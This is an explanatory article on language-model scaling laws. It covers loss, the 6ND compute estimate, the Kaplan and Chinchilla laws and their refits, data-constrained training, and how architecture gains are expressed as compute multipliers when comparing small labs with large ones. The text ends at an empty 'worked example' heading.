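# Scaling laws and why training compute can outweigh architecture improvements from small labs

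## What training compute, architecture and infrastructure are

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate how well a language model predicts text to the model's size, the amount of text it trains on and the amount of arithmetic the training takes. Researchers find them by training a series of models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The curves are smooth enough that researchers can use them to measure how much a better design helps. If the old design would need twice as much arithmetic to match the new one, switching to the new design has the same effect as doubling the arithmetic. The amount of arithmetic developers can use can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so many people think a small developer with a better design will usually still end up behind a large developer with an ordinary one.

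In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the best-known precursor of this view, the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge by a large margin. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had already overtaken systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton argued that researchers design as if their computing budget were fixed, while the cost of computation keeps falling. But the essay doesn't compare large labs with small ones, and cheaper computation helps both, so claims about labs with unequal budgets at the same point in time need separate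 evidence.

### Pretraining and loss

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Reflection AI's Beam model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, according to the Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Training adjusts the function's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes.

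Pretraining is the long first stage of that training. The training software feeds real text to the model and compares the model's probabilities at each position with the token that actually comes next. It calculates which small change to each parameter would have made the correct token more probable, adjusts all the parameters accordingly, and repeats this with the next batch of text. Early in Beam's pretraining, each of these steps covered about 50 million tokens. People don't need to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

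Loss is the measure of how badly the predictions went. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, take the probability that the model gave to it, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the sum looks like this:

| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability given to it | Negative natural log |
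|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The loss is the average, 2.765. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.02 would reduce it to 2.534. A loss of zero would require complete certainty about every token, which no model can reach on ordinary text because the writer could have chosen another word, such as "tea". Some authors report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 16, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The loss is therefore also called log-perplexity.

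Losses per token are not comparable between models that split text into different tokens, because a model with longer tokens has to predict more text at each step. Many developers therefore report bits per byte, which is the total loss over a text, converted from natural logarithms to base 2 and divided by the text's length in bytes. The three predicted words above, with their spaces, take up 22 bytes and have a total loss of about 12 bits, or 0.54 bits per byte.

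Developers measure loss on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, because a model can memorize its training text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss does not depend on the second training stage, which follows pretraining and uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code, solve science problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka adds that loss measures prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds that it still tracks perceived real-world performance surprisingly well.

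### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. (The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations a chip performs each second.) Developers seldom publish an exact total, but a simple approximation gets close:

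C = 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training. The coding-model developer Magic explains the factor of six in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). In the forward pass, when a token passes through the network, each parameter is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. The total is therefore about six operations per parameter per token.

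Beam shows how to apply the formula, including the step where it is easiest to go wrong. The model has 501.3 billion parameters in total, but it is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Most of Beam's layers contain 256 alternative blocks, the experts, and a small routing component sends each token to 8 of them. Only 23.4 billion parameters are active for any one token, and since idle parameters do no arithmetic, N is the active number. Reflection AI trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. That gives

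C = 6 × (23.4 × 10⁹) × (23.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using the total parameter count in the formula would have given about 7 × 10²⁵, an overestimate by a factor of 21. D counts a token each time it is used in training. Beam's training text contained 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and many of them were used more than once.

The 6ND approximation leaves out part of the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted part depends on the length of the training sequences, which developers don't always disclose. Magic estimates that it is a minority of the total for the models it compared, and uses 6ND for all of them to avoid guessing. On that basis, Moonshot's Kimi K2 took 2.95 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than Beam, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.67 × 10²⁴, about three times as much as Beam. These figures are good enough for comparing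 training runs whose compute differs by factors of ten, but the second digit probably isn't reliable.

### What a lab can change

Architecture is the design of the network, meaning what its layers compute and how they connect. Beam's architecture includes its use of experts and its attention pattern, in which five layers attend to only the last 512 tokens for every one that attends to the whole text. A network's size is separate from its architecture. Before the main run, Reflection AI trained much smaller models, from about 300 million active parameters upward, with the same ratio of width to depth. These models had essentially the same architecture as Beam at a smaller N, and they differed from it in compute.

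The recipe is everything besides compute that determines the result of pretraining. It includes the architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule that turns calculated adjustments into changes to the parameters) and the hyperparameters (settings such as how large each adjustment should be). Usage varies on whether the recipe includes the architecture. The *Beam Model Technical Report* includes it in a section called "Recipe", but not in the narrower "Training Recipe" section within it.

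Separating architecture from the rest of the training recipe matters because much of what is called better design has little to do with the network's structure. Reflection AI found that a widely used set of web-page filters would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its selected web pages on science, code and mathematics, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. Replacing the filters changed the recipe but not the architecture. Magic attributes its efficiency to the multiplied gains from tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data curation. So when a lab reports a large gain from its recipe, the architecture may account for only a modest part of it.

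The amount of compute depends on money and on training infrastructure, meaning the chips, networks, power, buildings and software that make a large training run possible. Beam's pretraining used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a little under four weeks. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the number of chips and that time gives an average of at least 220 trillion useful operations per second per chip, with all of them working on a single model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip commonly used as a unit of comparison. The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt, roughly the consumption of a million American homes. A site of that size takes about two years to build, much longer than a lab needs to adopt a published architecture.

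Software can be part of the recipe or the infrastructure. A software change belongs to the recipe if it lowers the loss for the same number of operations (FLOP), and to infrastructure if it gets more FLOP out of the same chips in the same time. Low-precision arithmetic, which stores numbers with fewer digits so that chips can work faster, is partly both, because it speeds up the hardware but may also harm learning.

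### Which labs count as small

A small lab here means a developer whose largest training run uses at least ten times less compute than the largest runs of its day, regardless of headcount or funding. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reflection AI's Beam used about 150 times less in pretraining (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), so Reflection AI is a small lab by this definition, even with thousands of expensive chips. The ratio is rough because the Beam figure excludes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips.

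The leading labs' side of the comparison is also uncertain, because they usually keep their training compute secret and the largest known run may not be typical of the best models. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them considerably less. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the statement in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Replying on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". If a rival's run took 10²⁶ FLOP, Beam's shortfall would be a factor of 30 instead of 150. That is still well past the threshold of ten, but a design gain is much more likely to make up for it.

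### The claim in exact form

Suppose a small lab trains with compute C and a rival trains with R times as much. Suppose also that the small lab's design is worth a factor m, meaning that the rival's recipe would need m times the compute to reach the same loss. The small lab then performs as if it had spent mC on the rival's recipe, while the rival has actually spent RC. The claim is that

if m < R, the design alone does not close the gap.

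The small lab is then behind by a factor of R/m. If R is 150 and its design is worth a factor of ten (m = 10), it is still behind by a factor of 15. If m exceeds R, the small lab is ahead, and the argument does not rule this out.

This inequality is close to a truism, and what follows from it depends on the values of m and R and on three unstated assumptions. The first is that m is fixed, although a design might be worth more at large scale than at small scale. The second is that the rival keeps its old recipe. If it copied the design, it would regain its full advantage of a factor of R. The third is that the labs can be compared on pretraining loss alone, which ignores what they do with their models after pretraining.

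The value of m also depends on the baseline. Magic estimates that, compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, its whole recipe is worth a factor of 45 on held-out research papers and 127 on worked mathematics problems. Magic's largest run with that recipe took 1.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so R was only about 6, and Magic got the lower loss despite using less compute. Against Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, R would be about 300. Outsiders can't tell what m would be in that case, because the leading closed labs don't release their pretrained models for comparison. It could be far lower than 45. Large labs improve their recipes too, and IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. Against such a rival, a small lab's m might be below one.

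Finally, the claim concerns who has the best model at a given date, which is a different question from who can reach a fixed level of performance cheaply. A design that is m times as efficient divides the compute needed for a fixed level by m, however much a rival spends. Magic estimates that matching DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretrained model would cost about half a million dollars. The two questions can have different answers because the frontier moves. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, through more chips, longer runs and better hardware. At that pace, a tenfold gain in efficiency equals about 17 months of growth in frontier compute.

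## How loss falls with model size, data and compute

Scaling laws describe how quickly loss falls as training compute grows. The faster it falls, the more a hundredfold lead in compute is worth.

Researchers train a series of small models with one recipe, fit a curve to their losses, and extend it to a compute budget they haven't tried. If they can, they then train one larger model to check whether its loss lies on the curve.

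The loss, or some part of it, nearly always follows a power law, meaning it is proportional to x^(-p), where x is the model size, the amount of data or the compute. Each tenfold increase in x shrinks the loss, or that part of it, by the same factor. If p is 0.1, the factor is 0.79, so the first tenfold increase removes 21% and the next removes 21% of what remains. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall on a straight line. This makes it easy to extrapolate by several powers of ten, which can be further than the trend holds.

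### The first laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error falls as training data grows. Working at Baidu, they tested translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained models on portions of each dataset, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best model size for each portion. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data. For models that predict words, the exponent was 0.066, so ten times as much text lowered the loss by 14%, and halving the loss would take almost 40,000 times as much. The exponents for speech and images were around 0.3. Existing theory predicted 0.5 or 1, and nobody could explain the difference.

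Hestness and colleagues also compared architectures. They found almost the same exponent for LSTMs, a standard language-model design of the time, and recurrent highway networks, which are built quite differently. Going from two layers to four made the LSTMs about 1.5% less accurate but did not change the exponent. A different optimizer lowered one curve by about 5%, again with nearly the same exponent. If better designs only shift the curve, a gain measured on small models carries over to large ones as the same factor. But this evidence comes from a few designs that are now obsolete, trained on fewer than a billion words, so it can't rule out exceptions at modern scale.

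In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method to compute and to the transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When one factor was scarce and the others were plentiful, loss fell as a power of the scarce factor, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Ten times the compute, split optimally between model size and data, lowered the loss by 11%.

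In the same experiments, Kaplan and colleagues held the number of parameters fixed and changed a transformer's shape, from a few wide layers to many narrow ones. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. However, with an exponent of 0.050, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute. The result also covers only the proportions of one kind of network, so it doesn't rule out that a different kind would do better.

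Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as training compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Developers largely followed it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, and all three trained on about 300 billion tokens.

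### The Chinchilla law

Two years later, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that these models were much too large for their compute budgets. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and analyzed them in three ways.

In one approach, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of several sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Because C = 6ND, a larger model gets fewer tokens for the same compute. A model that is too small can't represent enough of the patterns in language, and one that is too large is trained on too little text, so loss is lowest at a size in between. They found this size for each budget. The best model size and the best amount of data grew at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of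 compute.

Another of their methods fits a single formula to all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however large the model and its training data. The second and third terms make up the reducible loss. The second is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little training data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

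To test the result, the team looked at the budget DeepMind had spent on Gopher, nearly 200 times larger than the largest budget in the valley experiments. Their methods put the best size for that budget at 40 to 70 billion parameters, a fraction of Gopher's 280 billion. So they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting both models into the formula shows where the difference should come from:

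| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited training text added almost five times as much to its loss as its limited parameter count did. Chinchilla's smaller size raised the loss slightly compared with Gopher, but its additional training data lowered it by more.

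As expected, Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of text for comparing language models. It also answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, which has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. Chinchilla trained on more than four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages, and it used a better optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer. Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. But Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every benchmark they tried, and the optimizer and tokenizer alone probably don't explain that. Dividing the compute budget better between model size and data is itself an improvement to the recipe, since it lowers the loss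 without extra compute.

### From size and data to compute alone

The formula predicts loss from model size and data, but comparisons between labs usually start from compute alone. A little calculus converts the formula into one that predicts loss from compute.

1. Fix the compute C. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), and the loss depends on N alone: L = E + A/N^a + B(6N/C)^b.

2. Find the N with the lowest loss by setting the derivative to zero. After multiplying through by N, this gives aA/N^a = bB/D^b. At this point, a 1% larger model would lower the size term by exactly as much as the lost tokens would raise the data term.

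3. Solve for the best size and the best amount of data: N = G(C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (C/6)^(a/(a+b))/G, where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)).

4. Put these back into the loss. The size term A/N^a is now proportional to C^(-ab/(a+b)). By step 2 the data term is always a/b times the size term, so it shrinks at the same rate.

The compute-optimal loss is therefore

L(C) = E + K C^(-g), with g = ab/(a+b).

With the published constants, the scaling exponent for compute is g = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154, and K is about 1,070. The exponent g is smaller than both a and b because each increase in compute goes toward both more parameters and more tokens.

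| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 0.449 | 2.139 |
| 10²³ | 0.315 | 2.005 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.221 | 1.911 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 1.845 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.109 | 1.799 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, and a hundredfold increase removes about half. A developer with 150 times as much compute as a competitor, roughly the gap between Grok 4 and Beam, would have slightly less than half the competitor's reducible loss if both used this recipe. The absolute reductions shrink as compute grows. Going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP lowers the loss by 0.134, while going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ lowers it by 0.046 and takes a thousand times as much additional compute. These figures don't measure how much capability a developer gains from such reductions.

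### Why the 2020 and 2022 laws disagreed

Later work found that the learning rate schedule had little effect on the 2020 study's results, although Hoffmann and colleagues had reasonably suspected that it caused the study's error. The learning rate sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is, and developers usually lower it gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for every run, so the rate was still high at the end of shorter runs.

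Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues included the embedding parameters, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers, while Kaplan and colleagues left them out. The table is a tiny part of a model with many billions of parameters, but it can be half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song took a refitted version of the Chinchilla formula, removed the embedding parameters from the count, and simulated training runs over the range of sizes in the 2020 study. The best model size appeared to grow as C^0.78, or as C^0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants, close to Kaplan's exponent of 0.73.

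The count also helps explain why Kaplan's exponent for loss against compute, 0.050, was so much lower than 0.154. The rest of the difference arises because Kaplan and colleagues left out E and fitted the entire loss with a power law that falls toward zero. They noted that the real curve would have to flatten at some point, but they saw no sign of it in their data. The two exponents aren't directly comparable, because 0.050 describes total loss and 0.154 describes reducible loss.

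Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, attacked the same puzzle by experiment. They reproduced the 2020 set-up, then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs in all. On a large set of web text, the exponent for the best model size moved like this:

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.84 |
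| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their raw figure of 0.88 down to 0.73. Warmup is the first part of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. The 2020 study used the same warmup for all models, and it was so long that the smallest ones reached their best stopping point before it ended.

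All of these problems were worst in the smallest models. Porian and colleagues found that better warmup and tuning lowered the loss considerably in small runs but only slightly in large ones. Poorly tuned small runs therefore make the curve steeper than it should be, which overstates the benefit of scale.

### How far to trust the constants

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by Epoch AI, found two problems with the Chinchilla constants. The formula implied that a compute-optimal model of Chinchilla's scale needed about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper gave about 20, the ratio DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla. The error bars were also far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues had fewer than 500 runs, and errors that small would have required about 600,000.

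Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from the positions and colors of the dots in one of the paper's charts, then fitted the formula again. Two mistakes explained the poor fit. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The paper also printed b as 0.28 when the fitted value was 0.2849, a difference that changes the data term by about 13% at a hundred billion tokens.

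| | Published constants (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size exponent a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| Data exponent b | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent g | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Cut in reducible loss from 100 times the compute | 51% | 56% |
| Reducible loss at 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.221 | 0.143 |
| Fall in loss from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.112 | 0.080 |

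The refit is consistent with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter and makes the curve steeper. But its values in the last two rows are lower, because its higher floor, E, leaves less reducible loss at 10²⁴ FLOP. The next hundredfold increase in compute removes a larger share of that reducible loss, but lowers the loss by 0.080 instead of 0.112. An exponent quoted without its E can therefore be misleading.

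The two sets of constants still predict similar total losses in the range where there are data, such as 1.99 and 2.00 for Gopher. They differ on how much of that loss is irreducible (E), which is hard to estimate because all the runs have losses well above E. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E at 0.03, about a fifth of the reducible loss that their constants predict at 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate that a hundred times the compute removes about half of the reducible loss is reasonably robust to this uncertainty, but the uncertainty makes any claim about how close today's largest models are to the irreducible loss unreliable.

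### When fresh text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model sees each token once, which becomes harder to ensure as training compute grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by about 3% while developers increase pretraining compute fourfold. Developers can train on the same text more than once, and each full pass is called an epoch.

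The first detailed law for this case came from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data,

D′ = U + U R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs are then worth about 3.7 epochs' worth of fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. No amount of repetition is worth more than 16. In one of the experiments behind the law, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion. By this standard Beam isn't short of text, since its training averaged only 1.7 passes over the distinct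 tokens.

The weakness of this law is that it treats repeated data as useless at worst. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it, and its loss on new text rises (overfitting). Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in runs with many epochs, where their formula substantially underestimated the loss.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a term for the damage. In its simplest version the law is

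L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U.

Repeated tokens count in full toward the data term, but the last term adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its training text. P is a fitted constant. A longer version of the law has more fitted constants, so the penalty can more than double when the number of repeats doubles. The law was fitted to hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters.

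They then worked out the best configuration under each law for a given supply of text and compute, and trained all of them to compare the results, which few such studies do. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla law led to a model with 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs, which reached a perplexity of 20.4. The law of Muennighoff and colleagues led to 950 million parameters, 7 epochs and a perplexity of 19.3. The new law led to 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs and a perplexity of 17.7.

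The same tests show that a developer who adds compute without changing anything else can end up with a worse model. With half the compute and the same 500 million tokens, the configuration from the Chinchilla law had reached a perplexity of 19.0, which was better than the result from the law's configuration for the full compute.

Kim and colleagues studied how well models can do with 200 million training tokens and no limit on compute. With the usual settings, more epochs eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this by pulling every parameter slightly toward zero at each step, which makes memorizing harder. The best setting for the largest models was more than 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell smoothly with size as 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions.

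On that curve, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of the floor, so even a far larger model would barely lower the loss. Kim and colleagues got below the floor by separately training several models with 300 million parameters and averaging their outputs. Three of these together beat the loss predicted for an infinitely large single model. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination of methods. So when text is limited, a better recipe can reach a lower loss than the old one could with any amount of compute. However, the experiment used almost 70,000 times less text than Beam's training set. Their fitted curves suggest that the advantage persists with more text, but that is an extrapolation too.

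Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay at ten times the usual strength reduces the penalty for repeating data by about 70%. The exact form of the penalty is still unsettled. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) examines training on natural text mixed with rewritten copies of it. It reports that leaving out the penalty makes the typical error of the fit 1.8 to 3.4 times as large, and that the formula with effective data does no better than having no penalty. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compares the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues with a version that levels off, and finds that the version that levels off fits the measured curves better.

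### Present uses and failed extrapolations

Researchers now use these laws mostly for planning and as a baseline. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, fitted L(C) separately for several architectures. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and its loss matched the prediction. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses the same law as a baseline for measuring the harm from repeated text. Its three constants come from only six runs, which the curve matches to within about 0.015. That is a close fit for small models, but at 10²⁴ FLOP an error of that size would hide most of the benefit of doubling the compute, which lowers the loss by only 0.017 on the refitted Chinchilla constants.

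Developers often depart from the compute-optimal ratio on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model costs less to run, so a developer who expects many users may train a small one for much longer. Beam was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, or 47 per total parameter. Going below the best size takes only modestly more training compute at first, because loss changes fairly little near that size. On the refitted constants, a model half the best size needs about 1.2 times the compute to reach the same loss, and one a quarter of the best size needs about 1.9 times.

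Developers made the most expensive extrapolation error so far when they applied the 2020 advice on model size, which was based on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, to models with hundreds of billions. The Chinchilla law may have a milder version of the same problem, because Hoffmann and colleagues found that the curve of best model size against compute bends slightly downward at high compute. A straight-line fit may therefore still overestimate the best size.

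The formula also becomes less accurate outside the range of the runs used to fit it. On one set of runs in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. An alternative formula in the same paper roughly halved the error inside the range but was hardly better than Chinchilla's far outside it. The runs in these tests were all much smaller than frontier training runs. Because the leading labs disclose little about their compute, outsiders can seldom check whether the largest models match a law's predictions.

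Even a scaling law that predicts well applies only to one training recipe and one kind of text. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) cautions that scaling exponents aren't universal the way physical constants are, and that they can change with how researchers prepare the data. A lab that changes its data or architecture has to measure the curve again to know how much the next tenfold increase in compute will lower the loss.

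## How an architecture gain is measured in units of compute

A better design lowers the loss, but the size of the drop depends on how much compute the training run uses. With the published Chinchilla constants, a design that is as good as tripling the compute lowers the loss by 0.141 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by only 0.034 in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the curve is flatter at the larger scale. Researchers therefore express the gain as the increase in compute that would lower the loss by the same amount, which in this example is threefold in both runs.

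The compute multiplier is the compute that the old design needs to reach a given loss L, divided by the compute that the new design needs to reach it.

m(L) = C_old(L) / C_new(L)

On a chart of loss against compute, m is the horizontal distance between the two curves, whereas a comparison of losses measures the vertical distance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the same ratio as the "compute-equivalent gain". Its procedure measures the performance of a model trained compute-optimally with compute C, first without the improvement and then with it, and estimates the compute C′ needed to reach the second result without the improvement. The gain is C′/C.

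### Inverting the scaling law

Estimating C′ usually takes a scaling law, because nobody trains the old design at every possible budget. The compute-optimal law L = E + K C^(-g) gives loss from compute, and the estimate needs compute from loss. Subtracting E, dividing by K and raising both sides to the power −1/g gives

C(L) = (K/(L − E))^(1/g).

With the published constants, 1/g is about 6.5. Because this exponent is so high, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A design that removes 10% of the reducible loss is equivalent to doubling the compute.

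In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) compared an ordinary mixture of experts with a new kind that also routes tokens among alternative attention blocks. They trained both at four sizes, fitted a curve to each, and used the curves to estimate how much compute the ordinary design would need to match each result of the new one. At the largest size, it would need 1.22 times as much. Chen and colleagues mostly interpolate between runs instead of relying on a fitted curve. They take the loss that each run of the old design reached and use the new design's two nearest runs to estimate how much compute it needs to match that loss. This works as long as the new design has runs on both sides of that loss.

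### Constant gains and exponent gains

A new design can shift the curve or change its slope. To distinguish the two, we measure compute relative to a reference budget C₀ and let K₀ and K₁ be the reducible losses of the old and new designs at that budget. Both designs have the same irreducible loss E.

If the exponent stays the same, the old design's reducible loss is K₀(C/C₀)^(-g) and the new design's is K₁(C/C₀)^(-g). Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

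m = (K₀/K₁)^(1/g).

Compute has dropped out of the formula, so the multiplier is the same at every scale.

Now suppose that the new design also raises the exponent from g to g + d.

1. With compute C, the new design has a reducible loss of K₁(C/C₀)^(-(g+d)).

2. With compute C′, the old design has a reducible loss of K₀(C′/C₀)^(-g).

3. The two are equal when C′/C₀ = (K₀/K₁)^(1/g) × (C/C₀)^(1+d/g).

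4. Dividing both sides by C/C₀ gives the multiplier,

m(C) = m₀ (C/C₀)^(d/g),

where m₀ = (K₀/K₁)^(1/g) is the multiplier at the reference budget.

If the exponent rises by a tenth, from 0.154 to 0.169, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies m by 1.26. A design that only matches the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP is then worth a factor of 2.5 at 10²⁴ and 4 at 10²⁶. Conversely, if a design is worth a factor of three at 10²⁰ FLOP but its exponent is a tenth lower, the gain disappears by about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

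A single measurement gives m₀ but not d, so researchers test designs at several model sizes. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses the terms compute-independent and compute-dependent for the two kinds of advance. Chen and colleagues say constant gains are more common, though they also report several designs that raise the exponent.

Some gains fit neither formula. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a developer gained by switching from the 2020 advice on model size to the Chinchilla rule, with the architecture unchanged. Assuming the Chinchilla law is correct, their formula gives a compute multiplier of about 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The 2020 advice was close to optimal at the scale of the experiments it was based on, and it became steadily worse at larger scales.

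A difference in E, the loss floor, is harder to express as a compute gain. As the loss approaches the old design's floor, the compute that design needs grows without limit, and no amount can take it below the floor. The averaged models of Kim and colleagues, for example, had a lower loss than the one predicted for an infinitely large single model. The new design of Chu and colleagues had nearly the same exponent as the ordinary mixture of experts but a lower fitted E. That is weak evidence of a lower floor, since each curve fits three constants to only four points. Gundlach and colleagues treat E as a property of the text, the same for every model. Chen and colleagues likewise fitted E once, on the standard transformer, and used that value for all their variants.

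### A worked example

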